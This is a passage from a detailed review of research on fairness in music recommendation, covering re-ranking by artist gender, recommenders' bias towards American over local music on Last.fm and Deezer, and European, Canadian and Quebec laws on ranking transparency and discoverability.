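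Ferraro and colleagues conclude that the recommender influences fairness more than its users do, but this result comes partly from the design of their simulation. The simulation re-ranks the list in every round, so the rule that moves a woman to first place always puts her there, whatever listeners did before. Listeners can affect the next list only through retraining, and they add little to the training data. Under the third choice model, a listener plays about 1.6 artists per round, or about eight in five rounds, while each listener's history already contained at least 15.

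The choice models also leave out listeners who skip nearly all the women, search for something else or cancel a subscription, which are the responses a platform would worry about most. The researchers plan to test listeners with stronger biases. So far, the study suggests that mild differences in choice don't undo the effect of re-ranking over a short period.

### No live trial so far

Nobody seems to have published a live trial of re-ranking by artist gender. No independent team seems to have repeated the simulations either, since Bauer and Ferraro took part in all three. In 2021 they hoped to run tests with real listeners next.

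Epps-Darling and colleagues' Spotify study doesn't fill this gap, although researchers sometimes cite it as if it did. It was observational, and Spotify didn't change anyone's recommendations for the study. But the 2024 paper by Ferraro and colleagues describes it as a field study in which recommending more women led people to choose more women themselves.

The closest experiment to follow listeners over time is *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022), which gave 110 people in Southern Europe daily recommendations of varied electronic music for 12 weeks. It didn't test re-ranking by gender, but it shows that researchers can follow real listeners for months without access to a commercial service.

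In *The Role of Fairness and Diversity in User Choices and Perceptions*, Dinnissen, Khan and colleagues (2025) gave 18 people information about how fair and diverse their recommendations were and asked them to think aloud while making playlist choices. The information helped people reflect, but they chose by musical taste, sometimes against the values they had expressed. Telling listeners that a list is fairer may therefore have little effect on their choices if they don't like the songs.

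The other study, *User-Driven Fairness in Music Recommendations* by Khan, Nieuwkoop and Masthoff, let 42 people in the Netherlands, aged 19 to 25, set four sliders before a language model recommended ten songs. The gender slider ran from 0, for artists of the same gender, to 100, for diverse genders. The average setting was 43, a little below the neutral midpoint. A slight majority called artist gender important, and they moved the slider much further than the rest.

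Sliders don't force a correction on listeners who don't want one, but women's exposure then depends on the listeners who care enough to change a setting, and some of them may ask for fewer women. Participants felt more in control than with the services they normally used, but the study had no comparison group and didn't track what they played afterwards.

A streaming service could settle much of this by randomly assigning listeners to ordinary or re-ranked lists for several months. It could compare plays, skips, cancellations and searches for women artists, then give everyone ordinary lists again to see whether any change in listening lasted.

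### Changing the training or the playlists instead

*Recommender Systems for Sustainability* (2024) lists three ways to make recommendations fairer: changing the data, changing what the model learns to do, and re-ranking its output. In the second approach, training minimises a combined score:

prediction error + weight × unfairness

A larger weight reduces unfairness but increases prediction errors. It can change which artists the model selects, whereas re-ranking can move only those already selected. Engineers have to retrain the model to change the weight, but with re-ranking they can change λ immediately and see exactly which artists moved. Both approaches depend on how unfairness is defined. The survey's example compares accuracy for male and female users, which measures fairness to the audience, not to creators.

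A platform can also reserve some places for unfamiliar work, without using gender. *The Order of Recommendation Matters* tests a structured way of giving new creators exposure and finds that it helps most early in a platform's life, before bias has built up. How much women gain depends on who the newcomers are. If women make up 20% of the usual recommendations and 30% of the newcomers, reserving a fifth of the places for newcomers raises women's share of recommendations only to 22%.

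Editors can set targets for women on playlists. Several Dutch musicians said that a place on certain playlists practically guarantees thousands of plays, and that algorithms then recommend the song too. An editorial target could therefore start the feedback loop in women's favour. Some of the musicians preferred diversity playlists or a more diverse group of editors to changes in the algorithm.

Targets on one playlist may not achieve much, though. New Music Friday's editors already seemed to favour women in 2017, but the University of Minnesota cautions that this doesn't remove the wider difficulties women face. Deezer has instead published a separate chart for women. The music distributor iMusician argues that such a chart can inform later editorial decisions. A separate chart doesn't displace men from the main one, but it reaches only people who look at it.

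### Who loses places, and which women gain them

Re-ranking takes exposure from individual men who have done nothing wrong. With a λ of 7 in the ten-artist example, the man in first place drops to second and loses 37% of his exposure, while the man in ninth loses 4%. The rule doesn't take into account how well known an artist is, so an unknown man can lose his place to a famous woman. Several of the Dutch musicians objected in principle that an artist's gender shouldn't affect who gets recommended.

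Supporters can reply that the original order isn't neutral, because past exposure helped decide it. This is persuasive when there is evidence that a ranking undervalues women, but less so in the dataset with 112,291 listeners, where women's share of recommendations already matched their share of listening. A merit-based criterion would be a narrower correction, but the merit scores may contain the same bias. One Dutch musician argued that if mainly boys see artists they can identify with, fewer girls will take up music. This reason for re-ranking doesn't depend on the original order being wrong, but none of the simulations can test it, because their supply of artists is fixed.

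Listeners may also get music they like less. The accuracy scores don't show how much less, because an artist counts as a good match only if the listener had already played that artist. Recommending a woman the listener would love but has never heard counts as a mistake, so the reported loss of 4.9% may be too high. It may also be too low, since people who dislike the new lists might stop using them. A platform could start with a small λ and reduce it if skips or complaints rise, much as one of the Dutch musicians suggested for recommendations of unfamiliar music.

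Moving men down the ranking helps the women closest to the top, who are often already well known and may need the exposure least. In the 2024 simulation by Ferraro and colleagues, exposure was more unequal among women than among men, as measured by the Gini coefficient. FA*IR closed this difference, particularly with matrix factorisation, but it did the least to raise women's exposure overall. A platform that wanted to raise women's exposure and spread it more evenly could promote only women below a certain number of listeners. None of the three simulations tested this.

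Finally, re-ranking requires knowing each artist's gender. A researcher can measure a gap by carefully labelling a sample, but a platform that re-ranks has to decide how to treat everyone in its catalogue. Ferraro and colleagues note that gender information is scarce for new and lesser-known artists. One of the Dutch musicians, a woman who makes metal, objected to inferring gender from a recording because in metal you can't always hear whether the singer is a man or a woman. Epps-Darling and colleagues add that collecting gender data carries significant risks, and that some artists come out as nonbinary mid-career.

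Platforms could let artists state their gender voluntarily. This would avoid guessing, but many artists would not answer. The missing answers matter less if the re-ranking rule moves down only declared men. Women and nonbinary artists who prefer not to answer would then still benefit, whereas a rule that moves up only declared women would miss them. However, men could avoid being moved down by not answering.

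## Last.fm and Deezer: do recommenders favour music from the United States?

The Last.fm histories used in the re-ranking simulations also record where many listeners live, so researchers can test whether recommenders replace local music with music from the United States. Local music here means music by artists labelled as coming from the listener's own country. Most researchers have run algorithms on stored histories, as the studies of gender did. One group examined a live service in France, and others have recently tested playlists and a recommendation tool from outside.

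### American music on Last.fm

In *Traces of Globalization in Online Music Consumption Patterns* (2022), Lesota, Parada-Cabaleiro and colleagues examined what about 13,000 Last.fm users played in 2018 and 2019. American artists made 39.6% of the tracks and received about 45% of the listening. In the United States, American artists accounted for more than 60% of listening. The United Kingdom had the next-highest share for its own artists, at only about 30%. American music made up about half of all listening in Australia and Canada, while Finns, Poles, Russians and Turks played less of it than average.

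The researchers then trained two algorithms on random samples of about 100,000 tracks and examined each listener's top ten recommendations. In every country outside the United States, NeuMF, which uses a neural network, recommended more American music and less local music than listeners had been playing. For Germans, American music made up about 40% of past listening and about 50% of recommendations. ItemKNN, a simpler method, recommends tracks that have much the same listeners as the tracks a person already plays. On average, it recommended American music in about the same proportion as listeners had played it, and it gave listeners in Finland, Italy, Japan and Turkey considerably more local music than they had played.

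### A hundred rounds of recommendations

Lesota, Geiger and colleagues (2024) simulated what happens when such recommendations feed back into the training data in *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops*. As in the re-ranking simulations, they retrained each model on simulated choices, but each listener added only one new track per round. They ran the simulation for 100 rounds with 11,776 listeners and 99,897 tracks. Listeners chose from a list of ten tracks with a mild preference for the top, so the first track had about a 15% chance of being chosen and the tenth about 6%.

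The researchers compared six algorithms:

- Pop recommends the most popular tracks that the listener has not yet played.
- NeuMF is a form of matrix factorisation in which a neural network predicts how well a listener and a track match.
- MultiVAE compresses a person's history into a short code and predicts from the code what else they would play.
- BPR is the pairwise ranking method that Ekstrand and Kluver tested on Goodreads data.
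- LightGCN treats listeners and tracks as a network and describes each by its neighbours and their neighbours.
- ItemKNN works as described above.

Local music made up 18% of the average listener's history at the start. The table shows the recommendations in the last round, with changes relative to the original histories. Accuracy is a discounted cumulative gain score from the first round.

| Algorithm | Accuracy | Local share | Relative change in local share | Relative change in US share |
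|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pop | 0.03 | 9% | −47.5% | +15.6% |
| NeuMF | 0.08 | 11% | −39.7% | +17.0% |
| MultiVAE | 0.12 | 14% | −21.2% | +7.5% |
| BPR | 0.13 | 17% | −6.6% | +3.5% |
| LightGCN | 0.14 | 17% | −3.5% | +0.5% |
| ItemKNN | 0.26 | 18% | +0.4% | +4.8% |

The rows run from the least to the most accurate algorithm, and the loss of local music shrinks with each row. Six algorithms are too few to establish a rule, but a plausible explanation is that a model that has learned little about a listener recommends what is popular with everyone, which on Last.fm is often American music. The researchers ran every model with default settings, so better tuning of NeuMF might have reduced its loss of local music.

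Relative changes also make the local loss look larger than the American gain. Under NeuMF, local music lost about 7 percentage points. If American music started at about 40% of the average listener's history, a 17% rise is also about 7 points. The comparison is rough because local music is American music for listeners in the United States. At the country level, the algorithms other than NeuMF and Pop significantly raised the American share in only a few countries but reduced the local share in more. Lesota and colleagues conclude that music from foreign countries other than the United States was replacing some of the local music.

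### When the average stays the same

ItemKNN kept the average share of local music almost unchanged, yet it distorted individual listeners' histories more than any other personalised method. The researchers detected this with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions. Here the distributions are a listener's mix of local, American and other music before the simulation, H, and after it, H*. M is the average of the two:

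divergence = ½ × sum of H × log₂(H / M) + ½ × sum of H* × log₂(H* / M)

Each sum runs over the three categories, and an empty category counts as zero. The result is 0 if the mix has not changed and 1 if the old and new mixes have no category in common. Lesota and colleagues call the average across listeners "country miscalibration".

Suppose two Finnish listeners, Aino and Eero, both use two recommenders. The first pushes their tastes apart, and the second moves both slightly towards American music. The percentages are for local, American and other music.

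| | Before | After the first recommender | After the second recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aino | 60 / 20 / 20 | 80 / 0 / 20 | 55 / 25 / 20 |
| Eero | 20 / 60 / 20 | 0 / 80 / 20 | 15 / 65 / 20 |
| Average local share | 40% | 40% | 35% |
| Country miscalibration | 0 | 0.11 | 0.003 |

For Eero and the first recommender, M is 10% local, 70% American and 20% other. The "other" category adds nothing to either sum because its share doesn't change. The first sum is 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.1) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6 / 0.7), or about 0.067, and the second is 0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.7), or about 0.154. Adding half of each gives a score of about 0.11. Aino's score is the same because her shares change by the same amounts in the opposite direction. The first recommender would pass a check of average shares and the second would fail, although Eero listens to Finnish music and the first recommends him none.

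ItemKNN's miscalibration was 0.12, compared with 0.10 for NeuMF and 0.08 for LightGCN. Opposite changes in different countries can also cancel out. After 100 rounds with ItemKNN, the share of local music in Polish listeners' histories was 28.5% higher in relative terms, while the share in British listeners' histories was 15% lower.

Some of this miscalibration is probably due to chance. The average history contained 194 tracks, but the data could include people with as few as five. Adding 100 tracks to such a short history can change its mix a lot, even if the recommender has no bias. The gap between ItemKNN and LightGCN is therefore more informative than either score alone.

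ItemKNN also stayed closest to listeners' original mix of popular and obscure tracks, so fixing popularity bias would not necessarily fix the mix of countries.

### Which countries' listeners were most affected

Listeners in Finland, Poland, Russia, Japan and Italy had the highest miscalibration under most of the algorithms. For these countries and three others, the table compares the share of local music in listeners' histories with the share in NeuMF's recommendations.

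| Country | Listeners | Tracks by its artists | Relative change in local share | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,582 | 39,614 | −3.3% | 0.058 |
| United Kingdom | 823 | 15,522 | −6.1% | 0.099 |
| Brazil | 1,064 | 2,236 | −29.5% | 0.099 |
| Finland | 420 | 2,260 | −35.0% | 0.126 |
| Poland | 1,040 | 1,709 | −46.7% | 0.121 |
| Russia | 1,162 | 1,888 | −49.0% | 0.115 |
| Italy | 222 | 1,506 | −56.6% | 0.135 |
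| Japan | 101 | 1,796 | −66.5% | 0.179 |

Lesota and colleagues suggest that Brazilians fared better than Finns because the training data contained more of them. That can't be the whole explanation, because Russia had more listeners than Brazil, and Poland had nearly as many. Brazilian music may also be easier for an algorithm to recognise as a separate taste. In the 2022 data, Brazilians accounted for 80% of listening to Brazilian artists, while Poles accounted for 66% of listening to Polish artists and Russians for 56% to Russian artists. The Japanese result is the least certain, since it is based on 101 people.

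### The same test on Deezer

Last.fm attracts enthusiasts who like to log what they play, and they may not resemble the customers of a streaming service. *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?* (Matrosova, Louail and colleagues, 2024) repeated the 2022 test on the March 2019 listening histories of 30,000 Deezer users, 10,000 each from France, Germany and Brazil. Three of the researchers worked for Deezer. The paper tested ItemKNN and NeuMF on stored data and did not examine Deezer's own recommender.

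The two audiences listened to very different music. In Brazil, local music's share of listening was 2.5 times as high on Deezer as on Last.fm. Seven of the ten tracks that French users played most on Deezer were by French artists, mostly rappers and dance producers. On Last.fm, only one of the top ten was by a French artist, and six were by British acts such as Radiohead and Portishead.

Matrosova and colleagues measured bias by subtracting the local share of each person's past listening from the local share of their recommendations, then averaging the differences:

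bias = average of (local share of recommendations − local share of past listening)

If one listener's history is 30% local and 4 of 10 recommended tracks are local, the difference is +10 percentage points. If another's history is 50% local and 3 of 10 are local, the difference is −20 points. The bias for these two people is the average, −5 points, so their recommendations contain less local music overall than their past listening. Differences in opposite directions can cancel out in this average, as with Aino and Eero.

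Several choices that have nothing to do with how a service treats artists reversed the sign:

| What the researchers changed | What happened to the bias |
|---|---|
| Dataset | NeuMF was biased against local music in all three countries on Last.fm, and towards it in all three on Deezer |
| Length of the list | One NeuMF result on Last.fm was negative for lists of 10 to 45 tracks and positive for lists of 50 to 100 |
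| Training on one country's listeners | On Last.fm, NeuMF's bias became positive in Germany and ItemKNN's became negative in Brazil |
| Source of the country labels | On Deezer, NeuMF's bias in Germany was negative when the label was the artist's country of activity and positive when it was the country of origin |

The results also varied by chance. Matrosova and colleagues trained each model 20 times, and NeuMF, when trained only on French Last.fm users, favoured local music in some runs but not in others. Many offline tests use a single run, which here could have supported either conclusion.

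Brazil had the largest bias towards local music in almost every setting. The researchers suspect this is because many Brazilians on Deezer play local music almost exclusively. Missing country labels may also contribute.

### What counts as local

Deezer labels artists by country of origin and by main country of activity. The researchers also used MusicBrainz labels, as the Last.fm studies had.

| Source of labels | French streams with a label | Local share of these | Brazilian streams with a label | Local share of these |
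|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer, activity | 76% | 50% | 41% | 48% |
| Deezer, origin | 75% | 34% | 36% | 37% |
| MusicBrainz | 76% | 38% | 38% | 38% |

French listeners could therefore be giving a third or a half of their listening to local artists, depending on the label. The uncertainty is much greater for Brazil, where most streams had no label. By country of activity, 19% of all Brazilian streams were definitely local and 59% were unlabelled, so the true local share could be between 19% and 78%.

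Missing country labels can also create an apparent bias. Matrosova and colleagues' formula counts a track without a label as not local. Recommenders tend to choose popular tracks, and popular artists are more likely to have labels. MusicBrainz had labels for 38% of Brazilian streams, and 38% of those were local, so the measured local share was 14%. If 80% of the recommended tracks had labels and the same 38% of those were local, the measured share would rise to 30%. The bias would be +16 points even if the recommender had not favoured Brazilian artists.

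Leaving out unlabelled tracks, as the Last.fm studies did, can exclude the artists a recommender is most likely to neglect. MusicBrainz relies on volunteers for its labels, and they know some scenes better than others. If they have labelled Brazil's internationally known artists but not its regional ones, the regional artists drop out of the study.

Country labels would not measure culture or language even if every artist had one. Angèle sings in French but comes from Belgium, so her songs don't count as local for French listeners, while David Guetta's English-language dance tracks do. MusicBrainz labels show the area an artist is mainly identified with, and they can be wrong. In the Last.fm data, the Norwegian band a-ha was labelled Dutch. In a study of language models that covered artists worldwide, Kruspe kept only the first country when a model named several, which discards musicians'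 ties to more than one place.

The best label depends on the question. Country of activity is more useful for asking whether musicians can earn a living where they work, while language may matter more for the future of songs in Finnish. A study of cultural traditions would need data on instruments and styles. A fall in the local share is therefore only weak evidence of cultural loss.

### Evidence from a live service in France

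Lumeau, Moreau and colleagues (2024), in *A geographical bias in a music streaming market*, studied real recommendations. Their data covered 5,500 French subscribers to a large European streaming platform over six months in 2019 and showed how each of about 15 million streams began. The platform's algorithms supplied 19% of streams, and playlists made by the platform or record companies supplied 4%. Listeners chose the rest through searches or their own playlists.

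For each song, the researchers subtracted the share of streams that listeners chose from the share that the platform or a label had pushed. After controlling for genre, popularity and type of record company, they found that this difference was 9.8 points higher for American songs than for French ones. Because the two shares add up to 100%, the pushed share itself was 4.9 points higher. If the platform and labels pushed 20% of a French song's streams, they would push about 25% of a similar American song's.

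The researchers describe an American bias, but British songs had a slightly larger advantage over French songs than American songs did, at 11.2 points. American songs led only among songs more than ten years old. Outside the top 1%, old American songs had an advantage of about 12.6 points over French songs, compared with 10.8 for British songs and 5.2 for songs from other countries. Inside the top 1%, the figures were 13.3, 10.5 and 2.1 points. In separate regressions, the extra advantage for old American songs came from algorithms, not playlists.

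This is better evidence about a working service than any of the simulations, but it has two weaknesses. First, the regression appears to give every song equal weight, although the average song had only 14 streams a month from these subscribers. It therefore describes how the service treats a typical song, while a few hits make up much of what people hear. Second, people may use recommendations for different music than they search for. Someone might search for a new French rap song by name but let the service choose old American soul during dinner. The service would then recommend more American music even if its recommendations matched everyone's taste.

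Lumeau and colleagues checked whether people who relied on recommendations simply liked old American songs more. Heavier users of recommendations actually chose slightly fewer of these songs themselves. The researchers also compared French streaming with paid downloads in 2017. Outside the top 1%, an old American song's market share relative to a French song's was 34% higher on streaming services than among downloads, but there was no such advantage in the charts. This comparison can't isolate the recommender's effect, since people who still bought downloads in 2017 may have had different tastes from subscribers.

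### Australia and the European Union, 2025 and 2026

Local acts' share of recorded-music revenue in Australia fell from 12% in 2021 to 8% in 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Australian local music is in decline, and UK, Canada aren’t far behind*, which cites a report that attributes the decline to recommendation algorithms. Will Page, Spotify's former chief economist, has argued that these algorithms may recognise language but ignore geography, but Spotify's guide lists the user's rough location among the inputs. The decline alone also doesn't show that algorithms caused it, because Australians may have grown fonder of foreign music, or fewer successful Australian records may have come out.

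In *Is Spotify's AI 'killing' Australian music?*, Malik and Morrow (2026) analysed data collected in February 2025 on 5,000 Spotify playlists from the United States, Australia, Jamaica and four other English-speaking countries. They found no evidence that AI was "killing" Australian music, but the algorithmic playlists in every country closely resembled the American ones and were less likely than editors' playlists to include regional music. Established artists made 77% of the American tracks in the sample and 22% of the Australian ones, so a recommender that favours established artists would favour Americans even if it ignored nationality.

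Audience size may strengthen this effect. Limelight's *New research examines Australian music in Spotify algorithms* reports that Spotify has 115 million active users in North America and 12.5 million in Australia. If the service trains one model on everyone, its data includes about nine North Americans for each Australian. However, the study compared playlists with one another, not with what Australians choose to play, so it can't show how much of the resemblance comes from shared taste.

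In Europe, Clarke, Vroonhof and colleagues (2026) gave lists of songs to a popular streaming service's official recommendation tool for their *Study on the discoverability of diverse European cultural content*. Side-Line's *Is Europe’s music being erased on streaming platforms like Spotify?* summarises the results. When a list contained no local artists, local songs made up close to 0% of the recommendations in every country tested. Adding local songs to the list raised their share of the recommendations by amounts that varied by country. In some smaller countries that share a language with a larger market, local songs made up a much smaller share of the recommendations than of the list.

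This last result is the clearest sign of bias, because the tool's recommendations did not match the mix of music it was given. The near-zero result is harder to judge, because a tool that matches a listener's taste should return little local music to someone who has played none.

### Is past taste the right target?

The Last.fm and Deezer studies treat a listener's history as the correct answer and count any departure from it as bias. This standard respects listeners' choices, including those of a Finn who prefers American music. But neither dataset separates plays the listener chose from plays a recommender started, so a model can match a history perfectly and still repeat an earlier recommender's mistakes.

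Matching past taste also fails to introduce local music to people who have never come across it, as the European test shows. Someone who moves to Sofia, or a teenager who has grown up on global playlists, might enjoy Bulgarian songs but would have no history of listening to them for a recommender to match. A service could occasionally recommend some and keep doing so only if the listener responded. Supporters of local quotas, such as those for French radio, would go further and set a minimum share of local music for everyone.

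The share of local music in each listener's recommendations can also be a poor measure of how artists fare. A Finnish band's exposure includes recommendations in Germany and Brazil, where it counts as "other" music. According to Creatives Unite's *Available but invisible* (2026), only 14% of songs in streaming charts across the European Union are by artists from another member country. Recommending more local music in every country could lower that share further.

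A rule that favoured local artists everywhere would help artists from some countries and hurt those from others. In the 2022 Last.fm data, Brazilians supplied about 80% of the listening to Brazilian artists, while Swedes supplied less than 10% of the listening to Swedish artists. These figures depend partly on how many Brazilians and Swedes use Last.fm. Still, the rule would probably help Brazilian musicians at home and shrink the foreign audience that Swedish musicians rely on.

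### Training on one country's listeners

A streaming service could train a separate model for each country, so that American habits no longer dominate the data. This seems well suited to a country like Poland, which has many listeners but contributes only a small part of the worldwide data. It also requires no country labels for artists, so missing or wrong labels can't distort the recommendations.

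The results on Last.fm and Deezer don't support training on one country's data as a general remedy. It moved NeuMF towards local music in Germany but moved ItemKNN away from it in Brazil. The Last.fm sample had only 254 French users, which helps explain why NeuMF's results varied so much between runs. A service entering a small market would have the same problem, though one with millions of French subscribers would not.

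A separate model for each country also has no data on a foreign song until someone in that country plays it. If an Icelandic band had fans in Germany but no listeners in Portugal, the German model could recommend it but the Portuguese model could not. A worldwide model with an adjustment for each country might avoid this, though neither study tested one.

dos Santos, Cler and Goussevskaia (2026), in *Music Similarity Learning in Sparse Latin Scenarios*, provide a related test using Amazon reviews. They trained a model to predict which albums and tracks have overlapping audiences from their descriptions, reviews and other details. When it ranked Latin items, a model trained only on other music scored 0.477 out of 1, almost the same as the 0.480 for a model trained on Latin music. Specialised training added little here, perhaps because there was so little to train on. About 56% of the Latin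 items had only one review, though so did 48% of the others before the researchers removed the rarely reviewed ones. "Latin" was also a seller's tag and not a country, so it could include an album made in Miami.

### Artists from Africa, Asia and Latin America

Studies of recommenders cover these regions thinly. The 20 countries that Lesota and colleagues examined closely in 2022 included Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Turkey, but none in Africa. They required at least 100 listeners and 1,000 tracks from each country, which makes statistical sense but excludes countries where few people use Last.fm. The Deezer test adds only more listeners from Brazil.

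A proposed remedy was also tested without music from the countries with the least listening. *Embedding Cultural Diversity in Prototype-based Recommender Systems* (Moradi, Neophytou and colleagues, 2024) modifies a model that describes each track by its similarity to a set of learned reference points. In the Last.fm data, these points clustered around American music, so the model described other music less precisely. The researchers spread the points out and described each track using only the nearest ones. Across four datasets of music, films and other products, this improved the average rank of items from underrepresented countries by about 2%, roughly a move from 50th place to 49th. Accuracy also improved slightly. Because the countries with the least listening were left out, the underrepresented group for music consisted of the Netherlands, Japan, Brazil, Poland and Norway.

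Recommenders that use language models may have different biases, because they learn from text as well as listening data. In Kruspe's test, the French model Mixtral named a few more African musicians than ChatGPT did, but mostly from countries where English is an official language. This suggests that the language of the training text matters more than where the developer is based.

Deezer has tested language models that write a description of a person's musical taste, which a recommender can use to choose songs. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (Sguerra, Epure and colleagues, 2025), 64 Deezer employees each rated 12 descriptions based on their own listening and five based on other people's. Descriptions got higher ratings when they were based on more American tracks and lower ratings when they were based on more rap. The link with American music is only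 a correlation in a small group of colleagues. The analysis by country covered just Brazil, Canada, the United States and four European countries, because too few participants had played music from anywhere else.

Better labels would make larger studies possible. Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Heard?*, point out that music datasets often group very different traditions under "world music" while dividing Western dance music into tiny subgenres. They recommend recording each piece's region, instruments and style, and consulting communities about sacred recordings. Their argument is based on interviews, and they don't measure any recommender. With such labels, a service operating in Lagos or Jakarta could compare the music it recommends there with the music people search for on their own, as Lumeau and colleagues did in France.

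## Laws on ranking and on showing local work

Lumeau and colleagues had a streaming service's own records, but a musician usually can't find out why a song reached few people. Some laws now require platforms to explain their rankings, assess the harm those rankings may do, or make certain work easier to find.

In the European Union, the Digital Services Act regulates online platforms in general, and the Platform-to-Business Regulation protects businesses that sell through them. Canada's Online Streaming Act and a newer Quebec law deal with how people find local work.

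| Law | Main duty | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | explain recommendations; the largest platforms must also assess risks | in force |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation | explain rankings to sellers | in force, but the European Commission has proposed repealing it |
| Online Streaming Act | make Canadian and Indigenous work available and visible | in force, but streaming services have no binding conditions on visibility yet |
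| Quebec's law | make original French-language work easy to find | adopted, but not in force as of August |

### Explaining a ranking

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires a platform that recommends content to describe its main criteria in its terms of service and explain why some matter more than others. The platform doesn't have to publish the weights or the code. Spotify's and Behance's guides already contain this kind of information.

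The duty applies to services that store material at users' request and show it to the public, such as Behance, Dribbble and Instagram. Spotify's and Deezer's catalogues fit this definition less clearly, because the services license most of their music from labels and distributors. Firms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of up to €10 million are exempt.

The Platform-to-Business Regulation requires a similar explanation for sellers. If sellers can pay for a better position, the platform must also explain how payment affects ranking. But the Regulation covers only services that help businesses sell to consumers. An illustrator who sells prints through an online marketplace can rely on it, but a designer on Behance whose clients are companies probably can't. Streaming is probably excluded too, because subscribers buy from Spotify and not from the singer. Musicians would then be unable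 to use the Regulation to find out how much Discovery Mode, Spotify's scheme for promoting songs in exchange for a commission, affects a song's ranking.

The Commission wants to repeal the Regulation as part of a package to simplify digital law, summarised in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Parliament and the member states' governments were still negotiating in October 2026, according to BILL's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, a page from an automated tracker. Göhsl (2026), in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus*, points out that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the most powerful platforms, uses definitions from the Regulation, so legislators would have to renegotiate the Act before repealing the Regulation.

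Article 27 would stay in force after the repeal, so sellers on larger platforms would still get an explanation of recommendations. They could lose other protections, such as advance notice when a platform changes its terms.

### Assessing risks and opening the data

The Digital Services Act places heavier duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. Its first list, in April 2023, included Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, Pinterest and LinkedIn. Behance has less than 1% of the threshold number of users. Spotify has far more than 45 million listeners in Europe but wasn't on that list. The Act counts only the users of a company's platform services, which may not include people who only play licensed music.

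Every year, the designated companies must assess the risks their recommenders pose to fundamental rights, including the right to be free from sex discrimination. They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks and pay for an independent audit. LinkedIn might therefore have to examine whether its feed gives women's posts less exposure, if the effect is large enough to count as a "systemic" risk. But the Act doesn't require equal exposure or set a benchmark for women's share of it, so the result could depend on the benchmark the company chose. No published risk assessment or audit seems to have compared creators' exposure by gender or country.

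The largest platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In October 2025, a lower court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram keep a feed of this kind, because the apps kept switching back to the profiled one. The effect on creators depends on whether the platform orders the unprofiled feed by date, which tends to spread exposure, or by popularity, which concentrates it.

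Access to data could matter more. Since 29 October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request unpublished data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks in the EU. They must belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the research and be able to protect the data. They could use such a request to get the feed data that the LinkedIn tests lacked, but not to get data from Behance, which is too small to be covered.

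### What Canada requires so far

The Online Streaming Act came into force on 27 April 2023 and brought streaming services under Canada's Broadcasting Act. It lets the regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC), impose conditions on how services present Canadian work. Section 9.1(8) of the Broadcasting Act bars the CRTC from using this power to require a specific algorithm or source code. The CRTC can still require a result that a service could achieve only by changing its algorithm.

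On 21 May 2026, in Broadcasting Regulatory Policy 2026-95, the CRTC (2026) said that content is discoverable if audiences can get it and will see it even when they aren't looking for it. A platform therefore needs to do more than return a Canadian song when someone searches for its title. The CRTC also wants Canadian and Indigenous work to appear in general playlists and recommendations, not only in a section labelled "Canada".

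The law firm Cassels notes that the policy imposes no immediate obligations. The CRTC will set binding conditions for individual companies after another consultation. As of 26 August, it had not set the dates (Karadeglija, 2026, *CRTC to go ahead with implementing Cancon streaming rules U.S. opposes*). A separate review of audio services could change music services' obligations. For now, no federal rule sets the share of Spotify's recommendations that must be Canadian.

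The CRTC considered targets premature because the industry has no accepted way to measure visibility and because services define Canadian content differently. It expects each service to begin with a baseline. Its suggested measures include the amount of Canadian work in the catalogue, the impressions that work gets, the share of impressions that lead to a click, and listening. The first review of the whole sector will follow three years of reports, so it is unlikely before 2030.

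Measuring both impressions and clicks is sensible because exposure and attention can move in opposite directions. Suppose Canadian songs get 100 of every 1,000 impressions and people click on 5% of them, which makes five clicks. If the service doubles those impressions by adding the songs to playlists where they don't fit, and the click rate falls to 2%, they get only four clicks. A count of impressions also ignores position bias.

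The CRTC has begun to address the labelling problem that reversed some results in the Deezer study. On 29 October the CRTC (2026) launched a free database for identifying Canadian music. Its audio review may also produce better evidence on recommendations. The CRTC's *Transcription, Audience du 29 septembre 2025* (2025) lists information for that review, including the listening sources for a sample of French-language and Canadian music. If detailed enough, these figures would allow the comparison that Lumeau and colleagues made in France.

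### Quebec's law on French-language work

The Québec Official Publisher's *An Act to affirm the cultural sovereignty of Québec* (2025) protects a language rather than a nationality, covering original French-language work "from Québec or elsewhere in the world". The law would probably benefit the Belgian singer Angèle, whose songs didn't count as local for French listeners in the Deezer study, but it would not benefit a Montreal band that sings in English. The government still has to define what counts as original French-language work.

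The Act covers music and video platforms, and the government can extend it to other cultural content, which might include design portfolios. Platforms that meet criteria set by the government must register, and users must be able to switch the interface to French easily. The government can also set the quantity or proportion of French-language work a platform must offer and impose duties on "content recommendation, promotion or display". Unlike the federal law, the section that grants these powers doesn't rule out prescribing an algorithm. How far the powers reach will remain uncertain until the government uses them.

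A minimum share of the catalogue would not guarantee exposure, because a music service could add thousands of French songs and never recommend them. A video service could also reach the minimum by removing English titles. If 50 of its 1,000 titles are French, it can go from 5% to 10% by adding 56 French titles or dropping 500 English ones. Geist (2026), in *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S. in Opposing the Quebec Online*, expects services to cut English-language programming for this reason. Geist, a law professor who opposed the bill, also argues that it is unconstitutional because broadcasting is a federal matter. A minimum share of recommendations would affect exposure more directly but interfere more with what listeners get.

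A platform can instead agree with the culture minister on other measures for up to four years, if they achieve the law's aims at least as well. The minister would need an agreed measure of visibility to judge whether, for example, a promotional campaign does as much as a minimum share of recommendations, but the CRTC found that no such measure exists.

The minister must report at least every three years on the availability, discoverability and consumption of French-language work. Platforms must supply the data, but the Act gives the public no right of access to documents containing that data. Independent researchers may therefore be unable to check the minister's conclusions.

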